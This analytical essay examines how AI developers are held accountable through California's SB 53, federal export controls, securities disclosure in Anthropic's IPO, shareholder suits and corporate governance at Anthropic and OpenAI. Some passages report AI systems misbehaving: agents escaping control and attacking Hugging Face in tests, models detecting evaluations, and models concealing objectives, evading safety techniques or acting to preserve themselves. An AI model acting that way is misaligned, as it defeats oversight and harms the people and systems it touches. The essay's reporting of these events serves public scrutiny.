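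The public will see little of this because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal risk assessments and employees' reports from the state's public records law. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Secrecy is useful because a detailed account of how an agent escaped might help somebody repeat the attack, and companies may be franker in private. But injured users and investors will not be able to tell which developer had an incident.

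An investigation can uncover more than routine reports do. In late September, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI. Less than two months later, the state alleged in its lawsuit that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Few of those incidents can have caused the injury or catastrophic harm that would have required a report.

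The state also alleges that OpenAI stonewalled, supplying little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. When a coalition of states began an earlier investigation, the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). A developer can reasonably resist handing over security details that might leak. A court can settle the dispute by ordering disclosure under confidentiality rules, but this takes months, and the company may have trained another model by then.

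Lowering the reporting threshold would give officials earlier warning. Aviation offers a possible model. Pilots in the United States can report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA and receive limited protection from penalties, which encourages them to admit mistakes. California's arrangement is partly similar, since reports go to the emergency services office and not directly to the attorney general, but developers get no comparable protection for reporting candidly.

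Outside tests can check a company's account of its models. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that developers must disclose third-party evaluations in their SB 53 reports, but the statute does not require them to commission any. The European Commission can run its own evaluations, but people with the necessary skills are scarce, and developers want to hire them too. Since working on Ziosi's report, one contributor has joined California's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

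Employees are the remaining source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Employees who face retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight notes that relief is limited to court orders and legal fees. Someone who loses shares worth millions of dollars would have to seek compensation under another law. California's general whistleblower statute offers damages, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous release may be legal.

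SB 53's new protection would not cover the testers in the bathroom case, because bad advice about household chemicals falls far short of a catastrophic risk. European employees have had stronger protection since August 2026, when the EU's general whistleblower rules began to cover breaches of the AI Act. Those rules provide for compensation and require an employer accused of retaliation to prove that it acted for another reason.

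### Federal pressure without a licensing law

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the overall result is a licensing system in practice.

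The power to stop sales is a far stronger sanction than most of the fines legislatures have chosen. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A model offered online has users all over the world, which is probably why a restriction on exports led to a general withdrawal. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the two models accounted for a tenth of that, 19 days without them cost about $240 million, equal to 240 maximum penalties under SB 53.

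This power made Anthropic accountable to the government, but the public has little way to judge how officials used it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose details of the voluntary AI testing framework. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't easily prepare for them or show that officials applied them unequally.

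In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government used its position as a buyer to push for fewer restrictions. In response to Anthropic's limits on military use, the president ordered the government to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label can drive away defence contractors as well as the government. Losing contractors' business could easily have cost Anthropic more than losing the original contract, which was worth up to $200 million.

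Anthropic challenged these measures in court. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked them, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and elected governments have a stronger claim than companies to decide that. But a customer can reject a supplier's terms without labeling the supplier a security risk. The dispute gives every developer a financial reason to accept whatever uses the government wants.

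### Whether developers should need approval before release

None of the three statutes requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. One argument for requiring approval is that fines and damages cannot fully deter harms too large for any company to pay for. The requirement could also ease the race between rivals, because a rule that applies to every developer removes most of the commercial disadvantage of being cautious.

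The government can already delay a release informally, so without a licensing statute, developers may in practice face licensing without published rules. A statute could set the criteria and a deadline for each decision, and let developers appeal to a court. These protections matter more after the Pentagon dispute, because officials who resent a developer's usage limits could otherwise delay its next model for reasons unrelated to the model itself.

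The case against requiring approval is also strong. Officials would need tests that distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, but Anthropic's results on biological risk were ambiguous, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Agencies that license products tend to be too cautious, because the public blames them for a dangerous approval and rarely notices the benefits lost to delay. Approval would also favor large developers, which can afford lawyers and a month without revenue from a new model, over small rivals that may not survive the wait. Limiting the requirement to the few models above a capability threshold would reduce that burden, but developers would then have a reason to train models just below it.

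Approval before release may also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so requiring a licence to sell the models would not have prevented the attack. A regulator would have to inspect the test environment before the developer put a dangerous model in it. Inspectors might still have missed the flaw in July, as OpenAI did, but they could have required monitoring that did not rely on the victim to report the attack.

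## What developers must tell investors about safety

Regulators usually have to ask for a developer's safety records, but investors in a public offering receive an account of the risks before they buy shares. Anthropic filed its account, a registration statement, on 26 October 2026. The final version took effect on 18 November, when the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). American securities law severely punishes false statements in such a document, but it does not stop a company from selling a dangerous product if the company describes the danger accurately.

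### Which facts count as material

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, reviews a registration statement but doesn't vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's filing states that it is a crime to claim otherwise. A registration statement must describe the main risks of investing in the shares, known as risk factors. If this section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

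The rules cover material facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) requires courts to weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company.

The words "for the company" matter because a test based on investors' interests is least demanding when most of the harm falls on other people. In the earlier delay example, the developer faced a 3% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm, and expected to bear 10% of it. Society's expected loss was $3 billion and the company's was $0.3 billion, which is less than 0.02% of the value of a $2 trillion company. A court might still find the risk material, because investors care about rare large losses and damaged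 reputations.

### Liability before and after the sale

The two main rules are Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers fraud in connection with buying or selling any security.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement when it takes effect | Any public or private statement connected with trading, including an interview or blog post |
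| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to that registration statement | People who bought or sold because of the deception |
| Company's state of mind | Irrelevant | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Reliance on the statement | Usually no need to prove it | Necessary, but courts normally presume it for widely traded shares |
| Limit on damages | No more than the offering price | The loss that the deception caused |

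The Supreme Court described a company's liability under Section 11 as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements" in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983). Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they prove they investigated with reasonable care. They therefore have a personal reason to ask about test results before an offering.

Anthropic's offering shows how the limit works. The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Suppose they fell to $70 after the market learned that the registration statement was false. Someone who had paid $83 could claim $13 a share under Section 11. So could someone who had paid $111.50, but they would have to prove fraud to recover the other $28.50. If every share in the offering qualified, the Section 11 claims would total $12.7 billion. Anthropic could reduce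 that by proving that part of the fall had other causes, and most securities cases settle for a small fraction of the claimed losses.

In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that buyers must show that their shares were registered under the statement they are challenging. Once employees and early investors start selling older shares on the same market, many buyers can't show this.

Neither rule requires a company to announce every material fact as soon as it learns it. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements, although a half-truth can. After its offering, a listed developer could often keep quiet about a bad test result until its next required report, but it would risk liability if it boasted about its testing in the meantime.

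### How a safety failure becomes a shareholder suit

In the bathroom case, suppose the developer is a listed company. A suit might develop as follows:

1. The developer writes in its annual report that every model completes its safety tests before release.
2. The model's advice puts the customer and her neighbour in hospital. A newspaper then reports that testers had found the weakness and asked for three more weeks.
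3. The shares fall from $100 to $92.
4. Investors who bought after the annual report, and still held their shares when the price fell, sue under Rule 10b-5 on behalf of everyone in the same position.
5. The developer files a motion to dismiss. The investors must already have specific facts suggesting intent or recklessness, because federal law normally bars them from demanding the company's documents until the judge has ruled.

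If investors bought 100 million shares in that period, they could claim up to $800 million. The two people who breathed the gas might win $2 million between them.

The shareholders could easily lose. The developer's sentence is literally true, since the tests were complete. The shareholders would have to argue that it misled them by omitting that the testers wanted time to fix the problems they had found. They would also have to separate the effect of the deception on the share price from the effect of the accident, because the price might have fallen simply on fears of lost customers.

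A vague statement such as "we believe our models are safe" might not protect a developer. In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. If the developer's own testers disagreed, their disagreement would be a fairly important fact to leave out.

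### How cases over AI claims have ended

Most of the cases so far have been about companies that exaggerated what their AI could do.

| Case | What the company had told investors or clients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SEC against Delphia and Global Predictions | That they used AI in ways the SEC said they did not | Settled in 2024 for $400,000 in total |
| SEC against Presto Automation | That its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers | Settled in 2025 with no fine |
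| Shareholders against GigaCloud | That it used AI in its logistics | In 2025 a judge let claims over the registration statement proceed but dismissed the fraud claims |
| Shareholders against Tesla | That its driver-assistance software was safer and more capable than it was, according to the complaint | A judge dismissed the complaint in 2024 but allowed the shareholders to amend it |

The *GigaCloud* ruling shows why Section 11 is useful to shareholders, who did not need to prove intent for the claims that survived. *Tesla* is closer to a dispute over a developer's safety claims, and the shareholders' first attempt in that case failed.

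The best precedent for a concealed safety finding is a case against Google's parent, Alphabet, although it concerned a social network rather than an AI model. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in the network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. According to shareholders who later sued, an internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that there had been no material changes to its risk factors. Its shares fell when the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw. A federal appeals court revived the shareholders' suit in 2021, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million.

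Facebook had paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over a similar problem. It had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data when, according to the SEC, it already knew this had happened. The amounts in both cases were hundreds of times larger than the small AI settlements in the table, and both cases depended on what the company knew when it wrote the warning.

### What Anthropic told investors

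The risk factors in Anthropic's 240,000-word filing are about 69,800 words long, or 29% of the total. Reading them at an ordinary speed would take nearly five hours.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because of mistakes in specifying their goals or because they try to preserve themselves. Anthropic adds that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

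Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the company tells investors that a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment. If so, investors have reason to put less weight on reassuring test results in future filings.

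Anthropic also warns in its prospectus, the part of the registration statement given to buyers, that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay in the headline appears to be the one Amodei announced on 30 November. If so, attentive investors already knew about it when the shares rose that day, which is another reason to doubt that the rise was a reward for caution.

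The political warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are unusual for a company selling shares. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's public positions could lead to consequences including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Anthropic also lists existing disputes, including the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which a divided appeals court upheld in September. It expects to continue its political advocacy anyway.

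As quoted, these warnings include no probability, no estimate of the damage and no amount of revenue the company would sacrifice for safety. Yet Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes. The corresponding warning in the filing is only that people inside and outside the company have raised "concerns" about existential risk. Omitting Amodei's estimate probably isn't misleading, because it was already public and easy to find. But lawyers have good reason to keep such numbers out of a registration statement, because somebody could later sue over how the company arrived at them.

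Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did more than leave out numbers. He believes it also downplayed the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look more like a normal business. Investors would need evidence from inside the company to test that, but the charge is serious under Section 11, since a company can mislead buyers about its plans as well as its products.

### What is public about OpenAI's filing

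OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). The public cannot yet compare its risk factors with Anthropic's, because OpenAI does not have to publish the document until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

That may take a while. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reports that in September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion privately, after investors showed less interest than it expected in a plan to raise $30 billion.

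Rule 10b-5 also covers private sales, so OpenAI can't lie to private investors about the Hugging Face breach or the states' lawsuits. Unlike small buyers of listed shares, these investors can demand answers before they invest. But if they sue over a false statement, they may each have to prove that they relied on it, and whatever they learn usually stays confidential. Users and regulators learn more from a public offering, even though its disclosure documents are meant for investors.

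### Whether disclosure makes a company more careful

The argument that disclosure disciplines developers is strongest when they must disclose specific facts. Anthropic says that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". By saying "have been", the company admits that the danger has already materialised. Alphabet and Facebook got into trouble for omitting this kind of admission. A company that knows it must describe a failure accurately has some reason to avoid having one, and its directors have a reason to find out about failures that staff would prefer not to mention.

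A general warning can satisfy the law without changing what the developer does. A false registration statement that led to $12.7 billion in damages after a $100 billion accident would raise the share of the harm the developer pays for from 10% to about 23%, still below the 39% at which it would prefer the six-week delay. If the case settled for a tenth of those damages, the share would rise only to about 11%. The developer can also avoid this extra liability by adding a few pages that fully describe the danger and still releasing the model on time.

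Anthropic's candour about the dangers doesn't seem to have put investors off. The offering was the largest on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the share price then rose by a third. Investors may already have taken the dangers into account, since the company had talked about them for years. They may also have reasoned, correctly, that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares were for small investors, few of whom probably spent five hours reading the risk factors.

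The warnings weaken a shareholder's claim that Anthropic hid a danger, but they help an injured person show that the company could have foreseen it. Anthropic itself warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

Disclosure law gives a developer a strong reason not to lie about safety but a much weaker one to make its models safe. The law would do more for safety if it required developers to report facts they could not easily hide in general warnings, such as how many tests they shortened before a release and how often a model escaped its controls. Investors could compare those figures from one quarter to the next, and it would be much easier to prove that a figure was false than that a general impression was misleading.

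### Too little safety or too much

Shareholders can accuse a developer of concealing how little it spent on safety, or how much it was prepared to give up for it. The first complaint could follow an accident that reveals the developer skipped tests it had boasted about, and the second could follow a long pause that causes revenue to collapse. Anthropic's warning about slower growth would be a good defence to the second complaint, though Mowshowitz's criticism suggests how a shareholder might try to overcome it.

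So far, the complaint that developers are too cautious has come from customers. Subscribers suing over an alleged slowdown say it reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They are suing under competition law, so they don't have to show that anybody misled investors.

Damages in a securities case go to shareholders. People harmed by the developer's product receive nothing from an $800 million settlement over its annual report, and if the developer is short of money, the settlement may leave less for them. The company or its insurer usually pays, so today's shareholders largely compensate those who bought at an inflated price. A pension fund that belongs to both groups is in effect compensated with its own money, less the lawyers' fees. Critics of these suits have made this point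 for decades, and it is a good reason to doubt that the suits deter as much as the size of the settlements suggests. Personal payments by executives would deter more, but they are rare.

### A prospectus for the public

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that Anthropic should file a "Public Risk Statement" about AI's potential harms to everyone outside the company. He describes the modern prospectus as a correction to the railway manias, when people invested without knowing what could go wrong for them. He argues that AI calls for a second correction because Anthropic's prospectus counts harms only as possible costs to Anthropic.

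Chakravorti and Oxfam compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which records how severe each one is, who was harmed and whether a remedy exists. Comparing the register with Anthropic's prospectus, he finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills. The public statement he proposes would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that shareholders would benefit too, since savings that depend on poor oversight may not last.

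Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and this duty could serve as a starting point. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. The statute directs the report to stockholders, so Anthropic does not strictly owe it to the public.

His proposal is persuasive about the gap but less so about how one company could fill it. Some of his examples have nothing to do with Anthropic, such as the Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, or the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. A company can report its own incidents and complaints, but it can't say much about the gradual loss of skills across a profession that uses several companies' models, so a public body would have to collect that evidence.

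Enforcement is the larger difficulty. Investors can partly trust a prospectus because Section 11 makes falsehoods expensive. A public statement that nobody could challenge would not make the company accountable in Bovens's sense. States could perhaps treat a false statement as a deceptive practice. The duty would have to require specific figures, or companies would promise as little as possible, as they do under other deception laws.

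### Votes on AI at shareholder meetings

Shareholders can also ask for information without suing. Federal rules let them put proposals to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting, though most proposals are only advisory. Shareholders at several of the largest technology companies voted on proposals about AI in 2023 and 2024.

| Meeting | Proposal | Approximate vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 21% |
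| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 17% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sources of its AI training data | 36% |

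None of these proposals passed. The low figure at Meta understates other shareholders' support, because Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes, so more than 40% of the rest must have gone to the proposal. A vote of that size can still embarrass a board into publishing something. But the proposals were requests for reports, and none would have made a company delay a model.

The SEC has since made shareholder proposals a less reliable route. In November 2025 its staff announced that they would stop ruling on most requests from companies to exclude proposals for the coming season, which left boards freer to decide which ones to exclude. Under the ownership rules in force in 2025, someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares on the first day of trading could not submit a proposal until November 2027. The proposal could not then pass without the support of the founders, whose special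 share carries 50.1% of the general vote.

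## Who inside the company can put safety before profit

Executives normally decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the directors who appoint them can overrule them. Delaware law largely determines how directors may use that power, because Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial company and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all incorporated there. Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders, but neither group decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

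### What directors of an ordinary company may do

Delaware law does not require directors to make as much money as they can, as soon as they can, though many people believe it does. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally, the court will barely consider whether their decision was good.

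In the bathroom case, the developer's directors could therefore have ordered the three-week delay, even if it lost money. They needed only a plausible reason connected to the company's interests, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping retailers' trust. But the rule equally protects directors who considered the testers' finding and released the model anyway. They would have a good defence if shareholders sued, but not if the customer in hospital did.

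The belief that companies must put profit first comes in large part from *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Henry Ford had said he would rather use his company's profits to cut prices and employ more people than pay special dividends, and the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop him from expanding his factories, because the judges did not consider themselves business experts. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court let Time's directors pursue a long-planned merger even though many shareholders would have preferred to sell to Paramount at a high price.

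Directors' freedom to put safety before profit is limited. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down measures that the founders of Craigslist had taken to protect its public-service culture from a minority shareholder. The founders had openly rejected the aim of increasing the company's value for shareholders. A director of an ordinary company can spend heavily on safety and justify it as good for the business in the long run, but has a weaker legal defense after announcing that shareholders will never benefit.

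### The duty to watch for serious risks

Directors can also be liable for failing to oversee serious risks. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* (1996), they breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore the system's warnings.

Shareholders rarely win these claims, but two cases about dangerous products got past a motion to dismiss. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed the deaths of three people from contaminated Blue Bell ice cream. According to the complaint, the company's board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. In 2021, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, a judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. The directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle it. The money went to Boeing because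 shareholders bring such suits on the company's behalf.

Model safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. But Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulation, and Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk. In 2009, a judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored the danger of subprime mortgages. A statute such as California's SB 53 may therefore matter for more than its $1 million penalties, because it makes part of a developer's safety work a matter of legal compliance, which directors have to monitor.

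The *Caremark* duty requires directors to pay attention but does not dictate a particular decision. Those who read the testers' report, discussed it and chose a lawful release would probably have satisfied the duty.

### Where the pressure on directors comes from

If the law leaves directors so free, the pressure for quick returns must come mostly from other sources, such as shareholders, who elect the directors of an ordinary company and can replace them. A fund that thinks a company is moving too slowly can propose its own candidates.

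Executives and staff usually own shares, so a delay that lowers the share price costs them money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, but a 10% fall from that price would still cut the value of what each keeps by about $400 million.

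A private developer that spends more than it earns has to persuade investors to fund it again every year or so. Investors can refuse, offer a lower price for its shares or ask for more control, so managers may avoid a decision that would look bad just before a funding round.

Finally, a low share price attracts takeover bids. Once the directors of an ordinary company decide to sell control of it, the *Revlon* case (1986) generally requires them to seek the best price reasonably available. Twitter's directors accepted Elon Musk's $44 billion offer in 2022 despite his plans for moderating the site, and sued him when he tried to withdraw. After the purchase, he dismissed many of the people who moderated it. A developer's safety commitments could disappear in the same way unless its charter protects them from a new owner.

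### What a public benefit corporation adds

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's lasting benefit.

In the six-week delay described earlier, waiting cost the developer $0.39 billion and saved society $1 billion, including $0.1 billion for the developer. The directors of an ordinary company could justify the delay only if reputation or other long-run advantages made up the remaining $0.29 billion. The law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation count the whole $1 billion, which means setting s, the share of the harm they take into account, to one in the formula for that decision.

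Delaware law does not require directors to put safety before profit. It treats a decision as properly balanced if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares is not by itself a conflict. Directors who gave safety a little weight and revenue a lot would very probably meet this standard.

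Few people can ask a court to enforce the balancing duty. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law reserves these suits for shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, at least $2 million worth when that is less than 2%. For OpenAI, which is still private, 2% would cost about $25 billion at its latest reported valuation. Anthropic's threshold was similar until its listing in November, but is now $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price. A campaign group with a wealthy donor could buy enough shares to qualify and sell them afterwards, and so could a hedge fund that thinks Anthropic cares too much about safety.

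The customer and her neighbour have no such right, although the statute tells directors to consider people like them. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. One practical reason is that almost everyone has an interest in the long-term benefit of humanity, and a company that millions of people could sue over every trade-off would constantly be in court. But this leaves enforcement to shareholders, who as a group have the most to gain from a decision that favours profit.

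The status can still affect investors' expectations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the duty to balance might lead some investors to discount the shares. The price rose by a third on the first day of trading, so any discount was too small to spoil the offering.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The duty to balance says little about who does the balancing. Anthropic divides that power among five classes of shares.

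| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
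| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original arrangement, under which the number of directors the trust could elect was to rise gradually. It now elects four of the seven directors. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, and one director whom the company had not yet named in September.

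The founders decide those three elections because their share outvotes the public's. They vote it by majority, so any four of them can direct it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide as the public's do, according to Lichtenberg, so a serious quarrel among the founders would hand the decision to ordinary investors. The share disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days.

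The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Neither a hostile buyer nor shareholders with good reason to be unhappy with the directors could replace them all at once.

None of the four trustees in October was primarily an AI researcher. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others were former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a weakness if trustees have to judge a technical dispute themselves, but it matters less if their main job is to choose directors who will listen to the right experts.

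The trust's independence is also limited. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that reading is right, employees could decide a conflict between the founders and the trust. They may know more than the trustees about a dangerous model, but most of them also own shares.

Before the public offering, investors had a separate way to end the trust. A law paper described in Fortune (2026) rates Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's, but notes that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) reports reading the company's charter in October and finding no such power, and infers that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The trust is meant to reassure outsiders, so it was strange to keep that agreement private.

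Insulating founders from shareholders has advantages for safety, because founders can accept a bad quarter without losing their jobs. The registration statement warns investors that they might do so. But the same insulation would protect founders who became less careful. Companies with this structure are not necessarily bad investments. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures do not prove that founder control improves results, because promising companies may find it easier to demand such control.

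### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 tested whether a board with full legal power could exercise that power. A non-profit controlled the company's commercial business, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on the non-profit's directors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

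OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but almost everyone whose support they needed opposed them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, as did one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him. Microsoft offered the employees jobs. Many employees also had money at stake, because the company was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Within five days the company agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

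The evidence does not establish that the episode was a defeat for safety, though people often describe it that way. An outside law firm reviewed the episode and blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the two explanations may overlap. In either case, a board that wants to stop a popular chief executive has to convince the staff as well as have enough votes, and the 2023 board gave the staff almost no explanation.

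### What two attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI later proposed restructuring to raise money more easily. A non-profit's assets belong to its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can sue to protect them. This gave California and Delaware a strong bargaining position. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, OpenAI's first proposal would at best have let directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

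The final version, in October 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation under a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation held 26% of the equity. It also holds the company's Class N shares, which carry control, unlike Anthropic's Class N shares. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the foundation's board "sole power" to appoint the company's directors while the foundation keeps those shares. It also gives the board power to remove directors, though without the word "sole".

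Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the two states obtained. Those most important for safety are strong on paper.

| Condition | Weak point |
|---|---|
| On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission | OpenAI has not publicly defined which decisions count |
| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Its members are part-time, with no dedicated staff that critics could find |
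| The foundation controls the appointment of the company's directors | Its board may choose to give up the Class N shares |
| Within a year, a second director must sit only on the foundation's board | Nearly all the others still sit on both boards |
| The company must report publicly each year on its mission | The company writes the report |

OpenAI's mission-only duty is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance. In the six-week delay, Anthropic's directors could weigh the $0.39 billion, whereas OpenAI's would have to ignore the loss to shareholders. But OpenAI's directors can still make commercial arguments in terms of the mission. The company and the foundation share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most work) benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that this mission needs revenue, or that a delay would give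 the lead to a less careful rival.

The foundation has its own reason to want the company to grow, because it intends to spend the wealth from its stake on charity. Not For Private Gain valued that stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a 1% fall in the company's value would leave about $2 billion less for future grants. Anthropic's trust owns nothing that rises with the share price. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the agreement gives stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but she worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

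OpenAI has dealt with part of that problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director. He can observe the company's board but not vote on it. Two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run businesses that are notable OpenAI customers, joined both boards.

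### What came out in Musk's lawsuit
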